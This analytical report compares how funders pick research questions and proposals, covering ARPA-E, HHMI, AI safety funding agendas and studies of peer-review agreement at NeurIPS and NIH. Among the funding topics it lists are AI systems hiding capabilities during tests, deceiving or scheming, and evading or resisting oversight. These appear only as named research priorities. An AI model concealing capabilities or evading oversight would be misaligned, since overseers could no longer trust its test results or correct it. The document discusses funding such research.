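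DARPA's early role in developing the internet and GPS doesn't show how often managers choose well, because the supporters who cite these projects picked them out after they had succeeded. ARPA-E offers a better test because it collected reviewers' scores and then let its directors ignore them.

### When directors overrule reviewers

Goldstein and Kearney studied 1,216 full proposals that ARPA-E received between 2009 and 2015, of which it selected 31%. Each proposal had three reviews on average, with scores from 1 to 5. For each programme, Goldstein and Kearney identified which proposals would have won if ARPA-E had funded the same number but chosen those with the highest average scores. Of 165 completed projects, which received $393 million in total, 55% scored too low to have won that way.

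The directors gave the scores some weight. Each extra point in a proposal's average score raised its chance of selection by about 19 percentage points, compared with about 47 if they had funded strictly by average score.

Compared with a ranking by average score, they also favoured proposals that divided reviewers. A proposal's highest score helped predict whether a director would choose it, but its lowest score made no detectable difference once the highest was taken into account. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 have the same average as three 3s, and directors tended to prefer the first kind of proposal. CHNRI's averaging pushes this sort of idea down the list. When Goldstein and Kearney considered only proposals with at least three reviews, the preference for high top scores became stronger, but a more general preference for disagreement was no longer statistically significant.

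Directors also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative", even among proposals with the same average score. That result is less certain, because only 2% of reviews used the word affirmatively, and Goldstein and Kearney tested 15 words, so one strong correlation could easily be luck. Some decisions depended on how a proposal fitted with the others, not on how good it was on its own. The battery programme backed new materials, new manufacturing methods and batteries without lithium, because several different approaches had a better chance of reaching the target than several similar ones. A reviewer who sees only a few proposals can't make that judgement.

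The table compares the outcomes of the low-scoring projects with those of the projects that would have won on average score alone, after adjusting for programme, type of organisation and award size. Each range is the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, roughly a 95% confidence interval.

| Result by early 2016 | Share of all projects | Difference for low-scoring projects | Plausible range |
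|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −6 percentage points | −21 to +10 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +3 | −21 to +26 |
| Investment, a new company or other market activity | 32% | +3 | −14 to +20 |
| Any of these | 75% | +4 | −10 to +18 |

The ranges are too wide to support Goldstein and Kearney's conclusion that the two groups performed equally well on average. The data are compatible with low-scoring projects being anywhere from 21 percentage points less likely to 10 points more likely to produce a publication. Two comparisons did favour the reviewers. Projects that would have lost out in a ranking by lowest reviewer score were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application and 11 points less likely to produce any of the results in the table, although the evidence for the second difference was weaker. These comparisons overlap, because a patent application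 counts towards both. They may also be due to chance, since there were 15 comparisons in that part of the analysis.

Goldstein and Kearney acknowledge a more basic gap in the study. They could not see what happened to the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down. If those would have done much better than the projects funded in their place, overruling the reviewers was a mistake, even though the funded projects did fine. The oldest projects had also started only six years before the study ended, but a new energy technology can take decades to spread, and a single huge success could outweigh many failures.

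Still, the result is mildly encouraging for directors. If reviewers' scores predicted results well and directors added only their personal tastes, the low-scoring projects should have done clearly worse, but they didn't. Either the scores predicted little, at least for these early outcomes, or the directors knew something that the scores didn't reflect. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. If the scores predicted little, a lottery might have done as well as the directors and cost less.

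### Betting on people

A funder can choose scientists rather than projects and give them several years of freedom. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a US charity, does this for biomedical researchers. It tolerates early failure and judges its investigators on their long-term achievements. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, more often funds a defined project, with shorter review cycles and less room to change direction.

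Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared Hughes investigators with similarly accomplished NIH-funded scientists, giving more weight to those who most resembled the investigators before the investigators were appointed. They measured how much each group's output changed after the appointments, so a Hughes investigator who had always been more productive would not distort the result.

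The Hughes investigators later produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than the comparison group. Their research also changed direction in ways that suggested they were exploring new lines of work.

The method can't rule out that the institute is good at spotting scientists who are about to do their best work. Azoulay and colleagues could match scientists on their past papers but not on the quality of their ideas for the next five years, which a selection committee may notice in an interview. Hughes appointments also bring money and prestige, so the comparison doesn't show how much the freedom contributed by itself. A funder that only gave ordinary grant-holders longer deadlines might see a much smaller effect.

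A funder that supports people rather than projects also gives up control over the question. That is fine if it wants discoveries in biology and doesn't much mind which ones. But a regulator that has to know by next year whether a reactor component will crack can't rely on a metallurgist choosing to study it.

### Where agreement is worth the delay

All 165 ARPA-E projects together cost less than half as much as CMB-S4 would have. When one failure costs a couple of million dollars, an agency can let a director follow a hunch. Committing $800 million that way would be reckless, particularly when the project needs a polar station and decades of cooperation between two agencies and hundreds of scientists. Most of the delay in panel planning comes from getting agencies and scientists to agree, and a shared telescope can't be built without that agreement.

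The delay is much less useful for smaller projects, and P5 seems to have agreed. It generally didn't rank individual experiments costing under $50 million, and instead recommended a new DOE programme with regular competitions so that small teams could respond quickly to new opportunities. A plan for a whole field can set aside money in this way without choosing the projects in advance.

Programme managers have a harder time than panels defending their decisions to the people they reject. Goldstein and Kearney note that funders who pass over the highest-scoring proposals can face complaints about fairness and transparency. An applicant who loses in a ranking can at least see where the cutoff fell, but a manager's preference for another approach is difficult to contest. Publishing the scores with the manager's reasons would help, and would let outsiders check years later whether the reviewers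 or the manager had judged better.

IFP, a US think tank, recommends giving programme officers more power. It also suggests that agencies try "golden tickets", which let a single reviewer secure funding for a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. This would protect some unusual ideas while leaving most decisions with the panel. The scheme depends on reviewers using their tickets for work they believe in and not for their friends' proposals. Such favouritism is a bigger worry in a field where most of the experts know each other.

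## How do AI safety funders and institutes choose questions?

AI safety is a small field in which many experts know each other. In 2025, a think tank asked experts to score research areas, an international conference negotiated a common agenda, a British government institute invited proposals from researchers in any discipline, and a philanthropic funder published the topics it most wanted to support. Someone had to list the options before anyone could choose, and a question left off the list was less likely to be funded.

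### A survey of 105 research areas

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Only 53 did, or about 10%. Respondents picked the broad categories they knew about and said how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, with two statements about each area:

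- Importance: solving the area's core problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million of extra funding over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied the two averages to get a score out of 25:

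promise = average importance × average tractability

Multiplying the two averages penalises an area that does badly on either question. An area with averages of 5 and 2 scores 10, while one with 3.5 on both scores 12.25, although both pairs add up to 7.

The table shows the four highest-scoring areas, the area with the most ratings, and one that respondents thought important but hard to advance with $10 million. The number of ratings is in brackets.

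| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
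| Detecting hidden capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Controlling access to models and hardening their interfaces | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |

The top score depends on three people's ratings of importance and four people's ratings of tractability. If one of the three had rated importance 4 instead of 5, the score would have fallen to 19.83 and the area would have dropped to third. A rating of 3 would have put it sixth. The score for detecting hidden capabilities is much less sensitive to any one person's rating, because with 16 ratings a one-point change by one person moves the average by only 0.06.

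Overall, the survey collected about five assessments per area, whereas studies of CHNRI scoring suggest that a reasonably stable top 20 needs 45 to 55 scorers. O'Brien and colleagues call their results "directional" and advise readers to treat the survey as one piece of evidence among many. IAPS nevertheless suggests on its web page for the study that Congress and US agencies consider funding the most promising areas directly.

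The analysis left out 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question. That is sensible statistically, but an area may have few raters because few people work on it, which could be a reason to fund it. The 15 "most promising" areas were supposed to average at least 4 on both questions, but two averaged 3.86 and 3.50 for tractability.

For their survey, O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written papers that exemplified each area, then encouraged them to rate only areas they knew well. Many of the ratings therefore probably came from people who had chosen to work on the area they were rating. A gap between two areas' ratings may reflect how enthusiastic their specialists are. A larger sample would not fix this problem, and nobody can check for it because the survey was anonymous.

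This also weakens one of the main findings, that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues take it as a strong signal that good opportunities exist, but a researcher who thought their own area was unimportant or hopeless would probably have left it. Specialists know most about what $10 million could achieve, so a better design would still include them. It would also ask each respondent to rate a few areas outside their specialty, to show how much higher people rate their own.

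The tractability question puts slow or expensive work at a disadvantage. Respondents gave access control 4.75 for importance, higher than the second-ranked area, but doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much. Protecting the supply chain for AI software and hardware similarly scored 4.57 for importance but only 3.00 for tractability. A government could spend far more than $10 million on either. O'Brien and colleagues list such areas separately and recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years, but a reader who looks only at the ranking will miss this.

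The importance question also has a ceiling. An expert could strongly agree with the statement both for research that might prevent 200 deaths and for research that might prevent human extinction, because both pass the threshold for severe harm.

O'Brien and colleagues took most of their initial list from Anwar and colleagues' 2024 overview of open problems in language model safety. About 15 experts suggested changes, and the team decided which to accept. They restricted the list to technical work on or around AI models, so respondents could not rank research on regulation above the 105 areas listed. Respondents could name missing areas in a comment box, but no one could score those additions.

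### An agenda without a ranking

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference that April with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, academics from China and the US, and officials from several governments. A committee of eight academics wrote a draft based on the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of the evidence, and on existing research agendas, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The committee sent the draft to all participants, and several rounds of written and in-person comments followed. The final text was meant to capture points of broad agreement.

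The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities sorts research into three groups: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after they are built. It does not rank them. Rival companies and governments can agree more easily on a list if no one's topic has to be dropped or ranked below another, which may be why so many of them could contribute. Unlike P5, the panel that sets priorities for US particle physics, the Singapore participants had no budget to fit, so they could keep every topic. The list is useful to someone who wants an overview of the field, but much less useful to a funder who can afford only five projects.

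*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which followed a second conference that May, goes a little further. It picks out three priorities that recent developments have made critical:

- preventing and withstanding misuse, especially cyberattacks and sexual abuse material
- making models safer when anyone can download them
- finding tests and controls that still work when an AI system resists oversight

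It also lists the most urgent research in each of seven policy areas, such as biological security and child safety. But together those lists contain more than 30 research directions, in no order of priority.

Companies had input into both editions. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, contributed to the 2025 edition and sat on the steering committee for the 2026 one. Both editions highlight "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that developers could share without giving up much competitive advantage. A list built only from such areas would leave out work that might embarrass a developer or delay a product.

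There is little sign that this happened. The 2026 edition calls for independent testers to have secure access to models, and for ways to alert outside authorities when companies use powerful systems internally. More obviously, both editions exclude policy research, so neither considers how to study what the law should require of developers.

### An agenda with two rankings

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, did rank their options. The authors came mainly from Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, and RAND, a US research organisation. Their subject was narrower: protecting AI systems from theft and attack, and protecting everyone else from AI-assisted attacks. They chose priorities in stages:

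1. They interviewed five experts, out of 30 invited, and drew up a list of 60 possible projects.
2. Fourteen people at a workshop suggested more, then separately rated each project's importance before discussing their reasons.
3. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take.
4. The researchers looked up how much work was already under way.

They used these to produce two top-ten lists of projects, one ranked by average importance and the other by cost-effectiveness, which compares importance with the effort required and the amount of existing work. Effort includes money, complexity and the difficulty of coordinating people.

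The rankings for importance and cost-effectiveness are very different. A national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI came first for importance, while an online hub of security tools and guidance came first for cost-effectiveness. Only two projects made both lists: sharing information about incidents, and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents.

Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model and its data while the model runs, ranked fourth for importance but did not make the cost-effectiveness list. Respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey similarly rated it higher for importance (4.57) than for tractability (3.43). Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that many of the most important projects are also among the hardest.

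Funders should be careful with the cost-effectiveness ranking because it can favour small projects. A resource hub may be excellent value and still prevent few thefts. Once someone has built it, the next $10 million has to go elsewhere, and the importance ranking becomes more useful for deciding where. The panels were also small, so, as with small CHNRI panels, a different 14 people at the workshop might well have produced a noticeably different top ten.

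Irregular also had a financial interest in the results because it sells security tests and audits to AI developers. Its staff helped design the interviews and the workshop, where half of the participants worked in industry. Standards for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh for importance.

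Gekker and colleagues disclosed all this in unusual detail. RAND gave the disclosure to its peer reviewers and asked them whether the methods could have favoured authors with conflicts of interest. This is a good safeguard, but the review came after the workshop, so it could not change who attended. Republishing the rankings without the scores of anyone whose employer stood to gain would test for such bias more directly. Excluding these people from the start would have removed much of the workshop's expertise.

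### Two British calls for proposals

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute had already tried a different way of using outside reviewers, described in its *Strengthening AI resilience*, for its systemic safety grants. These grants support research on protecting hospitals, financial markets and other parts of society from AI-related failures.

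| | Alignment Project | Systemic safety grants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | More than 800 | More than 300 |
| Who chose the shortlist | UK AISI | More than 150 external reviewers |
| Shortlisted | 101 | 82 |
| Who assessed the shortlist | Expert reviewers and a moderation board | An expert panel |
| Funded | 60 | 20 |
| Usual maximum grant | £1 million | £200,000 |

The Alignment Project rejected most applicants at the first stage, when the institute had little information about them. About one in eight reached the shortlist, and three in five of those won funding. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limited first-stage applicants to 500 words on the problem and their solution, 500 on what they would deliver and when, and 200 on the budget, along with links to earlier work. The timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the results.

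The guidance sets out five criteria:

- Relevance: does the proposal fit the Project's aims and advance its priorities?
- Feasibility: can the team do the work with the time and money requested?
- Innovation: does it go beyond small improvements to existing work?
- Actionability: will it have tangible outputs that other people can use?
- Team: do the researchers have the skills and resources to deliver?

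None of these criteria measures whether one question matters more than another. Relevance comes closest, but it mostly measures how well a proposal fits the institute's existing agenda. The innovation criterion also discourages replication, because a team that wanted to check an influential alignment result by repeating the experiment would have to show that its proposal was original.

Shortlisted applicants spent about four weeks improving their proposals with a "research sponsor". The sponsors did not sit on the panel that assessed the final versions, which reduced the risk of people judging proposals they had helped to write.

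In the systemic safety grants, external reviewers made the first cuts and UK AISI made the final selection. This protects applicants whose ideas don't match the institute's interests, at least until the last stage, but it requires many qualified reviewers. Britain's research councils, which ran the process, already work with experts in the fields the grants covered, such as healthcare, law and telecoms. Finding 150 independent people who can judge alignment theory would be much harder.

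The institute could still check its first cut by sending a random sample of the rejected applications to outside reviewers and counting how many they would have shortlisted. Reviewing 20 or 30 applications would cost little compared with a £27 million fund.

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* covers some topics in much more detail than others, largely because the institute and its collaborators had worked on those topics. The institute warns applicants not to read the extra detail as a sign of importance and welcomes proposals on other topics. But applicants can more easily write a relevant proposal from a detailed list of open problems than from a short paragraph.

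UK AISI organised its agenda by discipline to attract people from other fields, and the call did attract them. The winners include the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour and are applying that work to the control of AI systems. A survey of people who had published AI safety papers would probably not have reached them.

Nothing equivalent has replaced UK AISI's Alignment Project. The institute had told researchers to expect a second round in summer 2026, but by August *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme was unlikely that year. The institute still expected to run other academic grant programmes. The change is awkward for newcomers to the field, who may have spent months preparing for the second round.

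### A philanthropic call

In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, listed 21 research areas and offered about $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. It marked eight areas as favourites, including control evaluations, which test whether developers could stop AI systems from evading human oversight. It warned that proposals in three other areas would face a high bar. Applicants began with a 300-word summary, and the funder aimed to reply within two weeks. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million.

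Open Philanthropy's staff wrote the list in consultation with technical advisers. They said it was biased towards areas their grant evaluators knew and was not meant to list the objectively most important directions. The bias has a practical justification, since evaluators make fewer mistakes on familiar subjects. But it means a funder's hiring can affect which questions get studied years later.

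The three areas with the high bar were model designs that are easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning systems much more capable than people. The high bar for new approaches is surprising because the same document warns that all the approaches under discussion may be inadequate for such systems, in which case new ones are badly needed. The most likely explanation is that good proposals of this kind are rare and hard to recognise. The funder had already met this difficulty when it commissioned reviews of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's theoretical work. A high bar avoids spending money on weak proposals, but it may also discourage the few good ones.

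### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Coefficient Giving's staff also look for projects that nobody has proposed. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page by MATS, a research training programme that places fellows with the funder, describes how staff assess these ideas. They interview outside experts and write up a possible project's importance, neglectedness and tractability. If the case is strong enough, they may pitch the idea to researchers or help found an organisation to do it. The team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, so these assessments can affect a large share of the field.

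Importance is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Neglectedness is how little money and effort others already devote to it. Tractability here usually means how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve. With those definitions, the three can be multiplied:

benefit per extra dollar = benefit of solving the whole problem × share solved per 1% more resources × percentage increase in resources per extra dollar

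Suppose solving problem A would be worth 1,000 units of benefit, and the world spends $50 million a year on it. Solving problem B would be worth 400 units, and the world spends $5 million a year on it. For both, a 1% increase in spending solves another 0.1% of the problem.

1. An extra $1 million increases spending on A by 2%, which solves 0.2% of the problem and is worth 2 units.
2. The same $1 million increases spending on B by 20%, which solves 2% of the problem and is worth 8 units.

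B is the better choice even though A matters more. The calculation assumes that returns stay constant over a 20% increase, which is questionable if B has too few researchers to spend the money well.

A funder can easily count neglectedness twice if the definition of tractability already includes it. O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents what an additional $10 million would achieve. Respondents should have given lower scores to areas they thought were already well funded, so the tractability ratings already partly reflect neglectedness. A funder who multiplied these ratings by a separate neglectedness score would penalise well-funded areas twice. UK AISI has approached neglectedness differently. According to its *Grants*, the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, was for research that would not happen without the fund's money.

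A neglected problem is not always a good opportunity, because researchers may have looked at it and given up. Neglect is also hard to measure when AI developers do some of the work privately. Funders can still look for research that companies have a reason to avoid. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of detecting capabilities that a model hides during tests. A developer that wants to satisfy a regulator may prefer a test that makes its model look less capable, so companies may invest too little in tests that reveal hidden capabilities.

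### Company money and shared opinions

Companies also help pay for the public programmes. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers. OpenAI's money is unlikely to have shaped the list of questions, because UK AISI announced the contribution with the first grants, months after it had published the agenda and closed applications. But the money could have affected which proposals won. The rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria, so a funder can decline to pay for work on a topic that is on the agenda.

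The Project's scope also suits companies. It covers how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Developers need answers to both questions to sell more capable products. They have less reason to pay for evidence that a particular product is too dangerous to release, and a funder without company money is better placed to support that work.

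Shared opinions may narrow the options more than money does, because the lists draw on each other. Most of the initial survey list came from the overview by Anwar and colleagues. That overview and UK AISI's agenda were both sources for the first Singapore document. UK AISI also refers applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit that developed much of the early work on AI control.

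Some of the people overlap as well. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, contributed to the 2025 Singapore document, co-wrote the security agenda and is one of the advisers who, according to UK AISI, guide the Alignment Project's research focus. Yoshua Bengio, another of those advisers, chairs the International AI Safety Report, helped lead both Singapore exercises and founded LawZero, which won one of the Project's 60 grants. Guiding a programme's focus is different from scoring its applications, and none of this shows favouritism. But if the survey, the Singapore documents, UK AISI and Open Philanthropy all recommend research on AI control, those are not four independent endorsements. The idea may have spread because it is good or because the same small group of people keeps helping to write the recommendations.

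The lists do differ on theory. Traditional machine learning theory ranked near the bottom in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, but the Alignment Project funded work in mathematics and learning theory. When funders have different priorities, an unpopular question has more than one chance of being funded. Losing a programme like the Alignment Project would therefore remove one of those chances as well as its £27 million in funding.

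A funder could also make its list less dependent on existing agendas by asking people for questions first and showing them those agendas only afterwards. The James Lind Alliance also collects questions before showing anyone a list. The funder could ask security engineers, economists and experts in other hazardous technologies. Many of their questions would be naive or already answered, and specialists would have to spend time sorting them.

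## How far do reviewers agree, and do their scores predict results?

UK AISI, ARPA-E and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ask experts to score proposals, and journals and conferences ask them to judge finished papers. The scores are useful only if they depend more on the work than on who reviewed it. One test is reviewer agreement, meaning how closely independent reviewers of the same work match in their scores or verdicts. Agreement doesn't make a verdict right, though. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) points out that two committees would agree if both chose papers by counting their references, but they would choose badly. A second test is whether work with high scores goes on to do better.

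### Two committees, same papers

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014, when they chaired the conference. The 2021 chairs repeated it on a larger scale, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. In 2021, the reviewers didn't know that a second committee was judging the same paper.

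Even committees that accepted papers at random would often agree, because both would reject most of them. If each accepts a paper with probability p, the chance that one accepts it and the other rejects it is:

disagreement under random acceptance = 2 × p × (1 − p)

In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7% of the papers on average. If they had accepted papers at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of them.

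| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees split | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Expected splits under random acceptance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's acceptances that the other rejected | 49% | 51% |
| The same share under random acceptance | 75% | 77% |

The committees did better than chance, but they removed only about a third of the disagreement that chance would produce. About half of the accepted papers would have changed if NeurIPS had rerun its review with different people. The estimate from the 2014 experiment was imprecise because each committee accepted only about 40 of the papers, but the later, larger experiment produced almost the same result. Submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, so growth doesn't seem to have made the decisions more arbitrary.

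The 23.0% disagreement rate is probably a little low. Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing the first reviews, and the analysis counts all of these as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%. Both committees would probably have rejected most of the withdrawn papers, so the true rate is likely between the two figures.

The two NeurIPS committees agreed much less about which few accepted papers to pick for talks or other special attention. One chose 29 and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. This is barely better than chance, which should worry any funder that can afford only a few of the proposals it receives.

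Few organisations have the resources to review everything twice. *The Review Lottery* (2026) tests a less demanding method, which estimates noise by simulating two committees from a conference's ordinary review records. With three reviewers per paper, the simulation came close to the 2021 result.

Discussion increases agreement within a panel but does little to increase agreement between panels. In 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before authors replied and reviewers conferred, and 0.586 afterwards. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite verdicts. Researchers who studied NIH-style panels found the same pattern. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between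 panels was −0.05.

### Strong proposals are hard to tell apart

The most discouraging result comes from *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), which recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. It found no agreement about the applications' quality, in either the scores or the written critiques. Reviewers also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score, so two people could see the same problems in a proposal and still rate it differently.

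But NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, so they were all good. In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee examined how leaving out weaker applications affects reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. They used scores from another US review organisation, where three reviewers had assessed each of 72 applications. Reliability for a single reviewer was 0.37 to 0.43 across all 72. When they kept only the best applications, it fell sharply and was sometimes zero, because there was little real difference left for reviewers to agree about.

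Limited variety among proposals doesn't fully explain the low agreement. In another experiment, 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, half of which NIH had turned down, and agreement was still low. A funder with money for one proposal in ten has to choose among strong proposals, so low agreement about them is a practical problem even if reviewers can spot the weak ones. In data from *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the best.

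Erosheva and colleagues reply that nobody had asked these reviewers to compare the best proposals with each other, and suggest doing so as a separate task. *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications* describes a two-phase competition in which 35% of applicants advanced to the second phase. Reliability was 0.54 in the first phase and 0.25 in the second. The phases used different criteria, so the comparison is imperfect, but a second round evidently doesn't guarantee that reviewers will agree about the finalists.

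### Do high scores predict results?

Much of the evidence on whether scores predict results comes from NIH, which records both. The largest analysis covered 137,215 research grants that NIH funded from 1980 to 2008. It compared grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's record and institution. A score about 10 percentile points worse was associated with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations, and 22% fewer publications among the 0.1% most cited of their year. Reviewers therefore seem to have learned something from the proposals that they couldn't have learned from a CV.

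In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percentiles, because NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores. Within that group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Given one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, choosing the one with the better score would identify the more cited grant 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a perfect percentile score, 17% produced no citations.

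Both results can be true because citations vary so much between grants, with a median of 116 and a standard deviation of 574. A 15% difference in the average is worth having across thousands of grants, but it is very little help in predicting which of two grants will do better.

The coin-toss comparison also makes scores look less useful than they may be. It treats a grant with 130 citations the same as one with 10,000 because both are in the top half, but the larger analysis found that scores were especially informative about the rare, very highly cited papers. Grants scored near the very top were likely to produce about 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1% than grants near the 10th percentile, which would double the average number. Fang and colleagues also couldn't adjust for a grant's age, so some of the variation that scores didn't explain reflects how long papers had been collecting citations.

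Their claims about the middle of the range are better supported. Only grants in the best two percentiles or so earned significantly more citations than the rest, and scores barely distinguished between grants from the 3rd to the 20th percentile. Funding lines usually fall in that range, so scores are least informative for the decisions that cause applicants the most anguish.

### Projects nobody funded

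Both analyses covered only funded grants, because a project that never happened has no results to count. This hides part of the relationship between scores and results. Suppose scores and results both followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.5 across all proposals. Among the top-scoring fifth, the correlation would be only about 0.26, because the scores there are close together and luck accounts for more of the difference in results. A funder that saw this weak correlation among its own grants could wrongly conclude that its reviewers had not helped it reject the other four-fifths.

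Low-scoring projects that do get funded are also unusual. About 1% of the grants in the larger NIH analysis had percentile scores worse than 50, and among these, worse scores went with more citations. Officials probably made exceptions for proposals where they saw something the reviewers had missed. These grants' success doesn't show how an ordinary proposal with the same score would have done.

Conference papers partly avoid the problem, because authors can publish a rejected paper somewhere else. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and counted citations seven years later. Quality scores correlated with citations at 0.22 among these papers, but at only 0.05 among the 414 accepted ones, which is indistinguishable from zero. Only two accepted papers had more citations than the most cited rejected paper.

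Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Some of that contrast may be another effect of the narrow range of scores, since accepted papers all scored fairly high. The untraced papers leave a further gap in the evidence, since many of them may have disappeared because they were poor.

### What citations leave out

Citation counts are a poor measure of a paper's value for safety. Cortes and Lawrence note that they don't capture whether industry or policymakers use the work. A short report might show that a company's test for dangerous behaviour doesn't work, leading the company to replace the test before releasing its next model. That report could prevent serious harm and still get only three citations, while a flawed paper that persuades hundreds of researchers to use the faulty test would get many more.

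Citations also depend on qualities that have little to do with whether a paper is correct. For accepted papers in the 2014 data, citations correlated more strongly with reviewers' confidence in their own reviews (0.25) than with their quality scores. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers make reviewers more confident and are also easier to cite.

A funder of safety research would do better to ask whether a result changed a decision and whether it survived later checking. Both are harder to measure than citations, and later checking can take years. Reviewers' scores correlate weakly with citations, but a correlation of any strength wouldn't establish how well reviewers judge what matters for safety.

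### Novel ideas and expert reviewers

Averaging scores may also count against novel research proposals, as it does against divisive ideas in the CHNRI method. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) argue in *Choose Your Moments* that this is one reason science funders seem conservative.

Choosing reviewers who know more about the topic doesn't reliably produce agreement. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders, having published their predictions and methods beforehand. They expected hand-picked specialists to agree more than general panel members, but the specialists agreed slightly less. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* also reports slightly larger gaps between the scores of pairs of reviewers with more expertise.

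That isn't a reason to use reviewers with less expertise. Experts may notice different flaws or belong to rival schools of thought, while outsiders may agree because they all rely on the same superficial signs, such as the applicant's reputation.

### More reviewers and fairer scores

The simplest remedy for disagreement is to ask more people. If one reviewer's score has reliability r, the average of k independent reviewers' scores has reliability:

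reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Hesselberg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which r ranged from 0.17 to 0.37, including 0.26 at Austria's national science funder. Researchers commonly treat an r of 0.75 as good. The table shows what the reported values imply.

| Reliability of one reviewer | 3 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 10 reviewers | Needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
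| 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 15 |
| 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 9 |
| 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 6 |

Assigning nine reviewers to every application to the Alignment Project would have required over 7,200 reviews. A funder could avoid most of those reviews by starting with three reviewers per proposal and adding more only for proposals near the funding line. The formula also assumes that reviewers make independent errors. In a small field where most reviewers learned from the same few people, a tenth reviewer may repeat the mistakes of the other nine.

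Some reviewers are harsher than others, and organisers can adjust for this statistically. If a reviewer usually scores papers one point lower than colleagues who read the same papers, the organisers can add a point to all her scores. Cortes and Lawrence used a version of this method in 2014, treating each score as a sum of three parts:

score = the reviewers' shared view of the paper + this reviewer's usual harshness or generosity + this reviewer's own view of this paper

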